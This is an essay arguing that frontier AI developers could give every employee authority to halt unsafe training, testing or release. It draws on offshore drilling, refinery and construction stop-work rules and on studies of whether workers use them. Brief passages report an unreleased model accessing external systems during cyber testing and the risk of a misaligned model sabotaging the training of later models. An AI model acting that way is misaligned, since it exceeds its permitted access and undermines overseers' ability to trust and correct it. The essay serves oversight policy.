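# Giving every employee of a frontier AI developer the authority to stop unsafe work

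## What stop-work authority is, and who can halt work at an AI developer now

Stop-work authority is a worker's standing permission to halt a job, including one that other people are doing, when the worker believes it is dangerous. Companies in construction, drilling, and oil and gas commonly grant it. In a typical case, a labourer doing another job on a building site might see a man working under a crane's moving load and shout for the lift to stop. The crane operator stops at once, without asking whether the labourer is right or has the rank to give the order. The people nearby discuss what the labourer saw, someone tells the supervisor, the man moves clear, and the lift resumes.

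*Stop-work authority*, a guide in the trade magazine Safety+Health, describes the same sequence of stop, discussion, notice to a supervisor, correction and restart. Any employee at any level can stop work, and a worker who does not understand the instructions or doubts their own skill at the task has reason enough to do so. A vice president of Cascade Environmental, a drilling and remediation firm in Washington State, told the magazine that his company averages about 30 stops a year.

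Stop-work authority lets a worker halt a job they believe is unsafe without first having to prove it. In most workplaces, a worker takes a concern to a manager, and the job continues while the manager considers it. A *call* is one use of the authority by one person. A *hold* is the short provisional stop that follows, before anyone has reviewed the call. A *holder* is anyone entitled to make a call, and a *false call* is one about work that was safe to continue.

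Under the proposal for AI, a *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) would give all its staff stop-work authority. Any employee could then halt the training, testing or release of a model.

### What it is not

A *right to refuse* lets workers decline a dangerous task themselves but not stop anyone else's work. Under this right, a man standing under a crane could walk away, but a labourer who saw him there could not stop the lift. The right has some legal basis in the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the 1980 Supreme Court case *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* for the rule that employers may not penalise workers who refuse because they reasonably fear serious injury or death. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work.) The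 paper adds that such a right would let a contractor stop their own work but would not halt a whole project. The right also fits AI poorly because an engineer who thinks a model could help a stranger build a weapon is in no danger at their desk, and if they decline to start the training run, a colleague can start it.

*Internal reporting* moves information up the company while the work continues. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a fairly full version. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, by name or anonymously, to the official who runs the policy or to at least one executive who does not answer to that official. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation and update its board every quarter. None of these steps stops the run or release that worried the reporter. The process also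 covers only breaches of the policy, and a model can be dangerous even when everyone complies.

*Whistleblowing* means taking information outside the usual reporting chain, often to a regulator or the press, and the law may protect the whistleblower. US law on government contractors, for instance, covers disclosures of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse warns that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree widely about the nature and timing of the risks. Whistleblowers cannot order work to stop themselves, though a regulator who hears of a danger may eventually do so.

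*Management's own power to pause* is easily mistaken for stop-work authority because managers used it in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recounts how the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic moved the start of a training run from November to January. In April, Anthropic (2026) also made explicit that it remains free to pause development in any circumstances it deems appropriate. These decisions are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop very expensive work when its leaders choose to, but not that anyone below them could have stopped it.

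### The work that someone might stop

Making a model involves a series of jobs, often done by different teams, and an employee might want to stop any of them.

A *training run* is a long computation, often using thousands of chips for weeks or months, that adjusts the billions of numbers (the weights) that make up the model. In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data. Later phases shape how it behaves. In an important later phase, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks involve writing code and using a computer, so the model acts on machines during training, while its builders are still unsure what it has learned. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should run without live internet access because the company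 cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its makers' intentions) to prevent harm.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it can do dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. Its findings are called *evaluation results*. Running the test can itself be dangerous. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

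*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Employees may have it write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model will be greatest inside the major AI companies. A model in heavy use there could interfere with the training of later models and with the evidence about their safety.

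*Public release* makes the model available to customers. An employee who called a stop at this point would delay the launch or, after the launch, ask the company to withdraw a product people already use.

OpenAI divides this work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Stop-work authority would apply between these reviews, to work that someone has already approved but that has begun to look unsafe.

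### Who can order a halt

A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of these documents, counted twelve companies that had done so. Nine had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These conditions cover when a company should stop but not who gives the order.

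Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. They make the final judgement on whether the company has assessed the risks adequately, and on any resulting plans for development or release. They do this when they approve a Risk Report, a document on the dangers of the company's models that comes out every three to six months. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, normally hear of the decision afterwards. But they must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

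Anthropic collects internal feedback from employees on each report, which goes to the two decision-makers and then to the board and the trust. This cycle takes several months, which suits a judgement about a whole group of models but does little for an engineer who has just found something alarming in a training log. Anthropic can also deploy a model internally between two reports and examine that decision in the later one. The policy includes no provisional stop that a person of any rank could impose while work is under way.

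Automatic stops have also become rarer. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Its policy still commits the company to delay in some competitive situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. In other situations a halt depends on judgement, so it matters who has the authority to decide.

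OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the decision among three bodies. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. If a model reaches the level OpenAI labels Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or the ability to improve AI itself, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Someone must first judge that the model has reached that level, and the rule gives no employee the power to stop a run while that judgement is pending.

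The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework and placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. eWeek reported that the company was already preparing another version in August, so anyone drafting a policy with OpenAI in mind may find that a newer version has replaced it.

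According to the December 2025 comparison, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes conditions for halting both deployment and development. DeepMind ties its precautions to "Critical Capability Levels", points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. A drafter needs the current version of the framework itself to identify the person or body that applies the halting conditions.

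No frontier developer appears to give ordinary staff the authority to halt other people's work. The evidence is firm for Anthropic, whose policy offers staff reporting channels, a chance to comment and protection from retaliation, but no power to stop anything. It is weaker for the others, since a company could keep such a rule in an internal manual, or a team could follow it by custom, without outsiders knowing. An engineer who looks after a run can presumably also end it with a command, but the company gave that access for other reasons. An engineer who used it to stop a colleague's run over a safety concern would have no policy authorizing it.

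### Where the proposal came from

The suggestion that AI companies should fill this gap is recent. In 2023 a post on an online forum discussed "carefully bootstrapped alignment", a plan in which a developer builds stronger systems in small steps, uses each one to help make the next one safe, and stops when it cannot tell whether the next step is safe. The plan needs people, including engineers, who treat readiness to stop as one of their main jobs. A commenter described stop-work authority in other industries and wondered whether something similar in spirit would be feasible at the top AI labs. Someone replied that this was their dream, but that it was several steps away from being achievable.

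Two years later Hastings-Woodhouse developed the idea further, in a design that would let even junior technical staff halt a training run and would require more senior approval the longer the pause lasted. The design was for a hypothetical project directly controlled by the US government, which limits how much of it a company can adopt. One advantage of such a project, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that it could fix a single set of thresholds for pausing without fear that the least careful company would gain by ignoring them. Private developers do have that fear. When Anthropic gave up its pause pledge, one of its executives told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It is far less clear whether a pause of an hour or a day would delay a developer enough to raise the same objection.

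### Two difficulties in moving it to AI

The labourer on the building site could see both the load and the man, but danger in a model tends to show up as an evaluation score or a few lines in a log, which most employees may never see. In 2026 Anthropic narrowed the access it promises to such information. Its policy had required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Since July it has promised the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest of that group. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and because some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely. The redactions may be slight, but employees would need information that is material to the risk to make a sound decision about stopping work. A company could therefore give everyone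 the authority to stop work while sharing the information needed to use it with only a few.

Some of the people closest to the danger are not employees. *Red-teamers*, who try to make a model fail or do harm to find its weaknesses, may be on staff or come from outside. *Data workers*, who write, label or rate the material for training and testing models, usually work for a contractor. Mathur reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who would work inside a developer with employee-like access. It is hard to say how much of the relevant work non-employees do. A policy that covered only employees would exclude them all, whereas the advice in Safety+Health is to cover everyone on the jobsite, including subcontractors and visitors.

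## What the oil, gas, refining and construction rules allow a worker to stop

A federal offshore safety regulation, 30 CFR 250.1930, requires the operator of an oil or gas platform or rig in US federal waters to give stop-work authority to contractors as well as staff. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), an agency of the Interior Department, enforces the rule. The current text is under *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. BSEE amended several neighbouring sections in June 2026 but left this one as it had written it in 2013.

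### The offshore rule, clause by clause

Suppose a contract painter on a platform smells gas near two welders who are about to light a torch. The painter can tell them to stop, because the operator's procedures must give "all personnel" the authority to stop work, and personnel means both the operator's own employees and contracted workers. When BSEE explained the rule in the Federal Register (2013), it wrote that the procedures also make anyone who witnesses a dangerous activity responsible for stopping it. The same clause gives the painter the right to refuse to work there. Workers must be able to do either "without fear of reprisal".

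The authority applies to an "imminent risk or danger", meaning something in the workplace that one could reasonably expect to cause death or serious physical injury, or significant damage to land, air, mineral deposits, or the marine, coastal or human environment. A worker can stop a job that threatens nobody aboard, such as pumping oil through a hose that looks likely to split over the sea. The definition considers how severe and how likely the harm is, but doesn't limit how soon it must occur. An operator might take "imminent" to mean within minutes, so anyone who borrows the word for another policy should decide whether it carries a time limit.

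Companies that commented on the draft wanted a narrower test. They argued that most offshore work carries some danger, which crews manage with barriers and controls, so the authority should apply only to unusual dangers, or to those both imminent and significant. BSEE agreed that most offshore work is dangerous but rejected the change because "significant" is hard to quantify. It added that each operator may determine which activities and risks its stop-work programme needs to address. Two platforms under the same rule could therefore have programmes that cover different activities and risks, and a contractor who moves between them would have to learn both.

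A call stops only the task or activity that poses the danger. The painter can stop the welding but not the platform's oil production.

Anyone who receives a stop-work call must comply immediately, even a welder who thinks the painter is wrong or who outranks her. The person in charge of the work must then make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way. The welders may only need to close the gas bottles. An orderly stop matters more during a heavy lift, because a crane operator who simply froze would leave the load hanging over the deck. Someone who knows the job has to lower the load. BSEE expects the person who made the call to discuss the problem with co-workers, supervisors or safety representatives.

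Work resumes when one designated person on the facility decides that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". The words "does not exist" allow for false calls, such as when the painter smelled something harmless. But the rule is unclear about what she has to believe before she calls a stop. Read literally, the rule gives her the authority when a danger exists, which she cannot know for certain, while the welders must stop work whether or not it does. The rule has no express protection for someone who makes an honest mistake, and a company that wants people to call early would do well to add one.

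The operator must record the decision to resume in writing as soon as practicable. It does not have to record who stopped the work or what they saw, so a company could comply and still have a poor record of its workers' concerns.

The remaining clauses make sure workers know about the authority. A *job safety analysis* is a written breakdown of a job into steps, with the hazards of each step and the precautions against them. Every analysis must include a standard statement of the stop-work procedures. The crew's immediate supervisor prepares it, and everyone taking part signs it. If a job is repeated under unchanged conditions, the person in charge may decide that the crew does not need a new analysis each time. The stop-work procedures are taught to new personnel at orientation and must be reviewed at every meeting that focuses on safety. The operator keeps records of this training for two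 years.

### Ultimate work authority

The person who decides on the restart holds *ultimate work authority*, the power to make final decisions about activities and operations on the facility. Under 30 CFR 250.1931, the operator must designate this person and make sure that everyone aboard knows who it is, including when the role passes to someone else. Only one person can hold the authority at a time, and when a mobile drilling rig works over a fixed platform, it must cover both. In an emergency, whoever holds the authority may take the action they judge most effective.

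One commenter told BSEE that the supervisor of the stopped task would often be a better judge of when to restart. BSEE disagreed because the person with ultimate work authority is responsible for the safety and operations of the whole facility. The supervisor probably knows the job better, but may not know that another crew is venting gas on the deck below. The supervisor also has a strong interest in finishing the job. Moving the decision up a level only partly solves this, because the person in charge of the facility also has to keep it running.

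BSEE also requires someone on site to have the final say wherever a crew is working. It rejected a commenter's suggestion that, for platforms with no permanent crew, the person in charge could be somewhere else, offshore or on land. The person who reviews a stop-work call can therefore go and look at the hazard, and nobody has to wait for head office.

Under these two sections, the painter can stop the welding, but it resumes if the person with ultimate work authority decides that the smell is harmless. She can still report the condition to BSEE, anonymously if she likes.

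### Why the offshore rule followed Deepwater Horizon

Before 2010, US regulators mostly encouraged offshore companies to manage safety well without prescribing a system. The Minerals Management Service, BSEE's predecessor, promoted a voluntary standard from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. In June 2009 it proposed to make four elements compulsory: hazard analysis, control over changes, operating procedures, and equipment maintenance. The proposal covered the areas where the agency had found the root causes of most accidents, and it did not include stop-work authority.

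In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. According to the Federal Register, the disaster exposed possible faults in the industry's safety culture and convinced the federal regulator that every operator needed a comprehensive safety management system. A rule issued in October 2010 required one. In September 2011 the government proposed further requirements, including stop-work authority and ultimate work authority, to address concerns the first rule had not covered. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement issued the final version in April 2013 and gave companies until June 2014 to comply with the stop-work provisions.

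Some companies already had stop-work programmes, and some commenters wanted these to stay voluntary. They pointed out that workers in past offshore accidents had hesitated to use them for fear of reprisal. BSEE replied that a mandatory programme was necessary to promote safety and make all personnel aware of their responsibility. This does not fully answer the objection, because a frightened worker may stay quiet under a mandatory programme too. But the law does put outside pressure on the company. An accredited independent auditor must lead an audit of the whole safety system every three years, and BSEE can fine an operator that falls short or start proceedings to disqualify it.

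### California's refineries: any worker may recommend, one operator may order

Stopping work is more complicated in a refinery, where a worker may want to stop a chemical process as well as a task. A refinery unit continuously heats flammable liquids and gases and moves them under pressure through furnaces, columns and pipes. Cutting the flow abruptly leaves the material and much of the heat inside. Pressure can then rise in a vessel with no outlet, and relief valves may release some of the contents. Sudden cooling can also strain pipes and joints until they leak. A safe shutdown follows a sequence, and someone who does not know the unit could cause the release they were trying to prevent.

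Safety rules treat a shutdown as hazardous work. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2017) from Cal OES, the California governor's emergency services office, explains a companion rule on accidental releases from refineries. The office widened the rule's definition of a process to make clear that it covers partial and unplanned shutdowns that involve highly hazardous material. Offshore operators must also have written procedures for normal shutdowns, emergency shutdowns and the startup that follows.

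California's worker-safety rule for refineries, section 5189.1 of title 8 of its regulations, gives different people different powers. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires each refinery to have "effective Stop Work procedures" with three parts:

- Any employee, including a contractor's employee, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
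- Any of the same people may recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of a unit, because of a *process safety hazard*. This is a hazard that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm.
- The qualified operator in charge of the unit may order that shutdown.

("Operator" here means the worker who runs the unit, not the company.)

Despite the name, the California rule gives most refinery workers only the right to refuse work and to recommend a shutdown. If the painter moved to a refinery and saw a pipe dripping, she could refuse to work beside it and urge the operator to shut the unit down. The rule would not authorize her to stop anything herself, though company policy might. Both the offshore rule and the California rule let someone who knows the work decide how to stop it. Offshore, that person must stop the work when the painter calls for it, but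 the refinery operator may reject her recommendation.

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board explained the state's choice in its *Initial Statement of Reasons*, which traces the rule to a chemical release and fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in August 2012. The board argued that employees are often the first to notice a process hazard and that operators and maintenance workers may be the only people who know certain things about a unit. It did not cite the danger of an abrupt shutdown as its reason for letting only the operator order one. It also described the rule as protecting employees who "stop unsafe work, shut down a process, and report hazards", which overstates the rule, since only operators can shut down a process. Still, the operator's power is substantial, because a trained worker on shift can halt part of a refinery and the clause does not require a manager's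 approval.

California requires better records than the offshore rule does. A refinery must document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down, so a worker's warning is recorded even when the operator rejects it. The refinery does not have to record the operator's reasons. Workers can also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports in writing within 30 days.

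Workers at a California refinery also have an unusually strong right to information. Employees and their representatives must have access to all the documents the employer develops or collects under the rule, including trade secrets, though the employer may require them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The board reasoned that they need material such as design specifications, metallurgy reports and investigations of near misses to operate safely. An AI developer worried about disclosing sensitive test results could likewise share them with employees under a confidentiality agreement.

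The stop-work clauses do not name anyone to approve a restart. The refinery's ordinary startup procedures presumably apply, but a policy copied from these clauses alone would leave the approver unspecified.

The Western States Petroleum Association, an industry group, challenged parts of the state's refinery regulations in two lawsuits, one filed in July 2019. The *Settlement Agreement* (2025) resolved both. The resulting amendments, set out in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), would leave all three stop-work powers intact but add that employers need not accept the recommendations of employee representatives. That addition mainly concerns safety reviews and would have little effect on these powers, since nobody has to act on a shutdown recommendation anyway. In August 2026 the published code still had the 2017 wording.

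### The Energy Department's contractors

Contractors run the US Energy Department's laboratories and nuclear sites. The department's *Chronic Beryllium Disease Prevention Program; Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006) established the rule for them, 10 CFR 851, after Congress ordered the department to regulate worker safety at its sites. The rule took effect in February 2007. Like the offshore rule, it lets workers stop work as well as decline it.

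The rule is stricter about when workers may stop work. According to the copy at FindLaw, a legal reference site, contractors must have procedures that let workers stop a task they reasonably believe poses an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or another serious hazard to workers. The workers must also believe there is too little time to report the hazard and have it corrected through the normal process. This second condition makes stopping work a last resort, so a worker who notices a problem on Monday with a job scheduled for Friday would be expected to report it.

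A separate clause gives workers the right to stop work when they discover that employees are exposed to imminent danger or other serious hazards. This clause has no time condition, but workers must use the right in "a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the contractor's approved procedures. The Department of Energy's poster on these rights, *Job safety and health* (2024), omits these requirements and lists a right to "stop work in imminently dangerous conditions". The short version is easier to remember in an emergency, but a worker who relies on it could be surprised later by the conditions in the full rule.

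The rule also protects a narrower group. The Department of Energy's *Worker's Rights* (2016), a plain-language guide, says the rule is meant to prevent workers from being killed or otherwise harmed at work, and the stop-work clauses don't mention danger to neighbours or the environment. Some of the worst hazards at these sites fall under other regulations. Under the department's *10 CFR 851* (2010), the rule does not apply to radiological hazards or nuclear explosives operations to the extent that those regulations govern them. The rule lets a worker stop a job over a falling load, but we can infer little from it about who could stop one over a radiation release.

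Nor does the rule name the person who restarts the work. The contractor's safety programme, which needs approval, has to settle that.

### Construction and company policy

In construction, stop-work authority comes mostly from company policy or the contract for a job. A company's policy ordinarily binds only its own people, but a main contractor can use the contract to require every firm on the site to honour a call to stop work from anyone there. An electrician working for one subcontractor can then stop a crane crew working for another.

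Company policies can set a much lower bar for stopping work than the regulations do. Under the Safety+Health guide, for instance, unclear instructions are reason enough to stop. This is sensible for small tasks, where a stop may last a few minutes and a single question may resolve it.

A company can narrow, ignore or drop a voluntary policy. There may be no regulator checking that managers honour calls to stop work, and a worker who suffers for making one has to rely on their contract or general employment law. An AI developer that adopted stop-work authority today would be in much the same position as a construction firm, because no specific law would back its promise to staff.

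The table sets out the main terms. The last row describes the approach in the Safety+Health guide, and individual companies' policies may differ.

| Rule or policy | Who may call | What may be stopped | What belief is needed | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore rule | All personnel, including contracted workers | The task or activity that poses the danger | Imminent danger of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm | The person with ultimate work authority |
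| California refineries: refusal | Any employee, including contractors' employees | The worker's own task | The task could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm | Not specified |
| California refineries: shutdown | The qualified operator in charge; other workers may only recommend it | Part or all of an operation or process | A process safety hazard exists | Not specified in the stop-work clauses |
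| Energy Department contractors | Workers at covered sites | Work that exposes employees to serious danger | Reasonable belief in an imminent risk, with too little time for normal reporting | Depends on the contractor's approved programme |
| Typical company policy | Any employee; ideally also subcontractors and visitors | The job in progress | A safety concern, including unclear instructions | Depends on the company, after the crew has told a supervisor and fixed the problem |

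### What "any worker may stop the job" means in practice

In most of these workplaces, stop-work authority lets a worker stop a nearby task, but rarely lets anyone shut down the whole enterprise. California's refinery rule does allow a halt on that larger scale, but only someone trained on the particular unit can order it. A company that let every employee stop a months-long training run would be going further than that rule, and would need a reason to think that an untrained person could not do damage by stopping the run.

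The worker also usually acts on something they can see, hear or smell, and offshore the job safety analysis lists the expected hazards in advance. The legal definitions reflect this physical setting, but the offshore one does not require the person at risk to be on the platform. Similar wording could therefore arguably cover an AI model that helps a stranger build a weapon. As with the whistleblowing law, it would be difficult to show that one could "reasonably" expect the harm.

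Workers who can stop a job also seldom have the power to decide when it resumes. Offshore, this division keeps the delay from a mistaken stop short, because the person with ultimate work authority is on site and can often settle the matter by inspecting the hazard. The delay would be much longer if the reviewer needed a week of tests to find out whether the worker was right.

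## Whether workers use the authority, and why they hold back

Workers stop jobs every day in some workplaces and almost never in others. The difference seems to depend less on the written policy than on how much trouble a stop causes for the person who calls it and for everyone who needs the job finished.

### How often workers stop a job

It is hard to tell whether Cascade Environmental's 30 or so stops a year are a lot without knowing how many people the firm employs and how often they face a danger worth stopping for.

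A commentary from IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, describes a construction company whose safety manager couldn't recall anyone stopping work under its stop-work policy. He had proposed the policy when he joined about ten years earlier, and he gave it much of the credit for the company's improved safety record, though he had only anecdotes to support this. The policy may still have helped, since workers had told him about conversations they'd had with each other about safety. The apparent lack of stoppages could also mean that workers were afraid to speak, or that the sites were safe anyway.

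Surveys can ask about the dangers that people let pass, which a count of stops leaves out. In 2010 the RAD Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,600 workers, mostly from oil and gas service companies, and concluded that they stepped in over only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. The figure appears in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015). (The board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to fine anyone.)

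The same report includes surveys that Chevron ran at its refinery in Richmond, California, before the 2012 fire. In 2008, 95% of 389 operators and mechanics wanted to be able to say that they stopped unsafe work by anyone at any time, but only 68% said they did. Another 19% said they did so only within their own team. The true figures may be lower, since people tend to overestimate their own courage and can't account for dangers they didn't notice.

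Observing workers on the job produced very different findings. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is an ethnography, a study in which the researcher follows people through their ordinary work. The lead researcher, Jop Havinga, spent three months inside a water utility. Most of the findings on stopping come from his shifts with six repair crews, ten operators in all, who fixed burst mains, leaks and blocked sewers. He rode in their trucks, watched them work, and asked about their decisions soon after they made them. He also interviewed supervisors and safety staff.

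These crews often stopped work. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs to another crew, sometimes after only looking at the site. Two-person crews with an excavator stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average. More than half the days Havinga observed included at least one stop. The operators regarded stopping as part of doing the job well, and new recruits swapped advice about when to pass a job on.

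Some of the difference from the surveys comes from how the study defined a stop. Havinga and colleagues counted one whenever a crew considered or decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members. This includes a plumber finding a pipe too deep to reach without an excavator. The crews also mostly stopped their own jobs rather than other people's, so their behaviour is better evidence about the right to refuse work than about a painter having to interrupt two welders.

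In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast *The Safety of Work*, the host David Provan raised the case of a pilot who refuses to take off in bad weather with 300 passengers aboard. Havinga agreed that there are probably many difficult decisions like this, but argued that safety researchers had overlooked a large number of easy ones. Provan had helped run an earlier study based on group discussions, and he pointed out that his team had never watched anyone decide to stop. People in a discussion are likely to recall an argument with a supervisor and forget a job they recently turned down. An ethnographer will see plenty of ordinary stops in three months but could easily miss a rare, frightening one.

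### What made stopping easy for the water crews

A water operator who wanted to stop called the scheduling office and explained what the job needed. The office then gave the job to someone else, without the operator having to persuade anyone that stopping was right. Members of the public had reported many of the faults vaguely, so the office often expected the first crew only to diagnose the problem.

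The operators had also learned from experience that stopping work was safe for them personally. One told Havinga that "you can stop and ask for help, and people take you seriously". Not all of them would stop if they were tired, but they all knew of colleagues who had done so without being punished.

The crews gave mostly practical reasons for stopping: another crew had better tools or more people, the job would outlast the shift, or the repair would cut off a neighbourhood's water around dinner time. Havinga checked these reasons against what he saw, including whether other crews in similar situations made the same choice. Many of the stops also made the work safer, since a bigger crew with the right equipment is less likely to get hurt, but the crews did not think of them as safety decisions.

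Crews found it harder to stop when stopping would leave a problem behind. They disliked leaving an open hole that someone could fall into, and they kept working when a customer had no water or when no other crew was free to take an urgent job. The operators at the most remote depot talked most about the burden on their colleagues. They were also more likely to hear what had happened to the jobs they passed on.

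Written rules had little influence. The utility required crews to complete a checklist before certain dangerous tasks and to cancel the job, or get special permission, if they could not meet every item. All but one crew said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained an impossible item. Some ticked the impossible items, while others left them blank or marked them with a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that the next crew would have the same tools and face the same list, so handing the job over would make nobody safer.

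Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once. An operator discovered that a repair was inside a railway corridor, where the rules required a rail observer, and he phoned the office without opening the checklist. Stopping made the job safer because the office could arrange for an observer. An AI developer that wrote a long list of conditions for halting a test could expect its engineers to treat the list as the water crews did, unless they could do something useful when a condition failed.

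### Why people stay silent

Provan helped to run the group discussions for *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018). The researchers held ten focus groups with people in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and asked what helped or hindered them in stopping unsafe work. They concluded that an individual's willingness to stop was only part of the explanation, and that the surrounding procedures, equipment and people also mattered.

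According to Havinga and colleagues' summary, workers worried about how others would react and whether anyone would believe them. They also disagreed about what was dangerous. Their experience and job security affected how easily they could speak up. Written authority helped because workers could cite the policy as their reason for stopping. This helps a junior employee, who can more easily tell a senior colleague "the policy tells me to stop" than "I think you've made a mistake".

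Workers in the RAD Group's survey said they let unsafe acts pass mainly because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or because they doubted they could get the work to stop. A rule against retaliation by managers would do little about the first problem, since the anger comes from a colleague. The second depends on whether people stop work at once when someone calls for a stop.

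Formal procedures can also discourage people from stopping work. For *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of dangerous industries in western Canada. He concluded that formal stops became counterproductive because they brought bureaucracy and a risk of reprimand. People instead protected each other with casual warnings, such as telling a co-worker that he was standing where something could hit him.

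Six interviews are too few to support such a sweeping title, but paperwork could plausibly deter workers from using the authority, and a company can easily reduce it. Greenshields also worries that a company may wrongly log these friendly warnings as near misses, which would presumably discourage people from giving them. A warning like this works well when the person who hears it can end the danger by stepping aside, but less well when the danger is in a process that many people are running, as in a refinery or a large training run.

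Some workers in several of the surveys feared punishment. At Richmond, the share of operators and mechanics who thought that stopping unsafe work "could get you in trouble" rose from 7% in 2008 to 12% in 2010. In the 2010 survey, only 39% thought that people who stopped work knew they would have support. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also highlights that the share of managers and engineers who would stop anyone's unsafe work at any time fell from 77% to 64%. That evidence is weaker because only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008. Even if nothing had changed, two random samples of these sizes would show a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

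Workers on the Deepwater Horizon reported similar fears in the weeks before the 2010 explosion. Transocean, the rig's owner, had hired Lloyd's Register, a firm that assesses ships and offshore equipment, to study its safety culture. Two inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March and spoke to at least 40 Transocean workers in focus groups and individual interviews, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times coverage. The workers said they often saw unsafe behaviour. Many also feared reprisals for reporting mistakes or other problems, according to a Times passage reprinted in Harper's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010).

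Other answers in the same survey were much more encouraging. According to a passage quoted in the Ebling Group's blog post *Fear Kills*, almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action if the matter was "within the immediate control of the rig". More than 97% felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements. Workers may well feel free to propose a better handrail but be afraid to admit a mistake or challenge a schedule set onshore. A company that asks staff only whether they feel able to "raise concerns" could miss this difference.

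The survey covered speaking up in general, so it cannot explain why nobody stopped the operation that led to the explosion. It does show that fear and openness to suggestions can exist in the same crew.

Workers also judge danger by how their coworkers react. If everyone else looks calm, a worried worker may conclude that they know something she doesn't, while they conclude the same from her apparent calm. IRMI's commentary calls this pluralistic ignorance, and adds that people may wait for someone else to act. Someone who has done a risky task many times without injury may also stop seeing it as risky.

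### Richmond: they advised a shutdown but did not order one

Several of these pressures arose on the afternoon of the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Chevron's policy gave any individual the authority to stop unsafe work. At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August, an operator on routine rounds found a puddle beneath a pipe that carried hot, flammable oil. The pipe was dripping about 40 times a minute, and the operator saw that it could not be isolated from the rest of the unit, so stopping the flow would mean shutting the unit down.

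The operator's supervisor and the shift leader thought the leak was serious but not bad enough for a shutdown. They called the refinery's fire department, and over the next few hours about 40 people gathered at the scene. Inspectors told the group that recent measurements showed the pipe wall was thick enough to last until 2016, so the group suspected a small local fault, such as rubbing against a support, and hoped to clamp it while the unit kept running. Firefighters began stripping the pipe's insulation to find the hole. A flash fire broke out, and the group decided to continue.

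One section of the pipe had corroded until it was extremely thin. It ruptured at about half past six and released a cloud of vapour around 19 employees. All of them survived the fire that followed, six with minor injuries, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the next few weeks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded there had been enough time to shut the unit down, or at least to make it much safer.

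Several people saw the danger, and some recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally used stop-work authority. One employee told investigators that after giving an opinion, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another asked whether they should stop and rethink the job. The operations management present answered that this was an emergency and the work had to be done at once. Everyone else seemed to agree, so the employee dropped the matter to avoid taking "flack for stopping the job myself".

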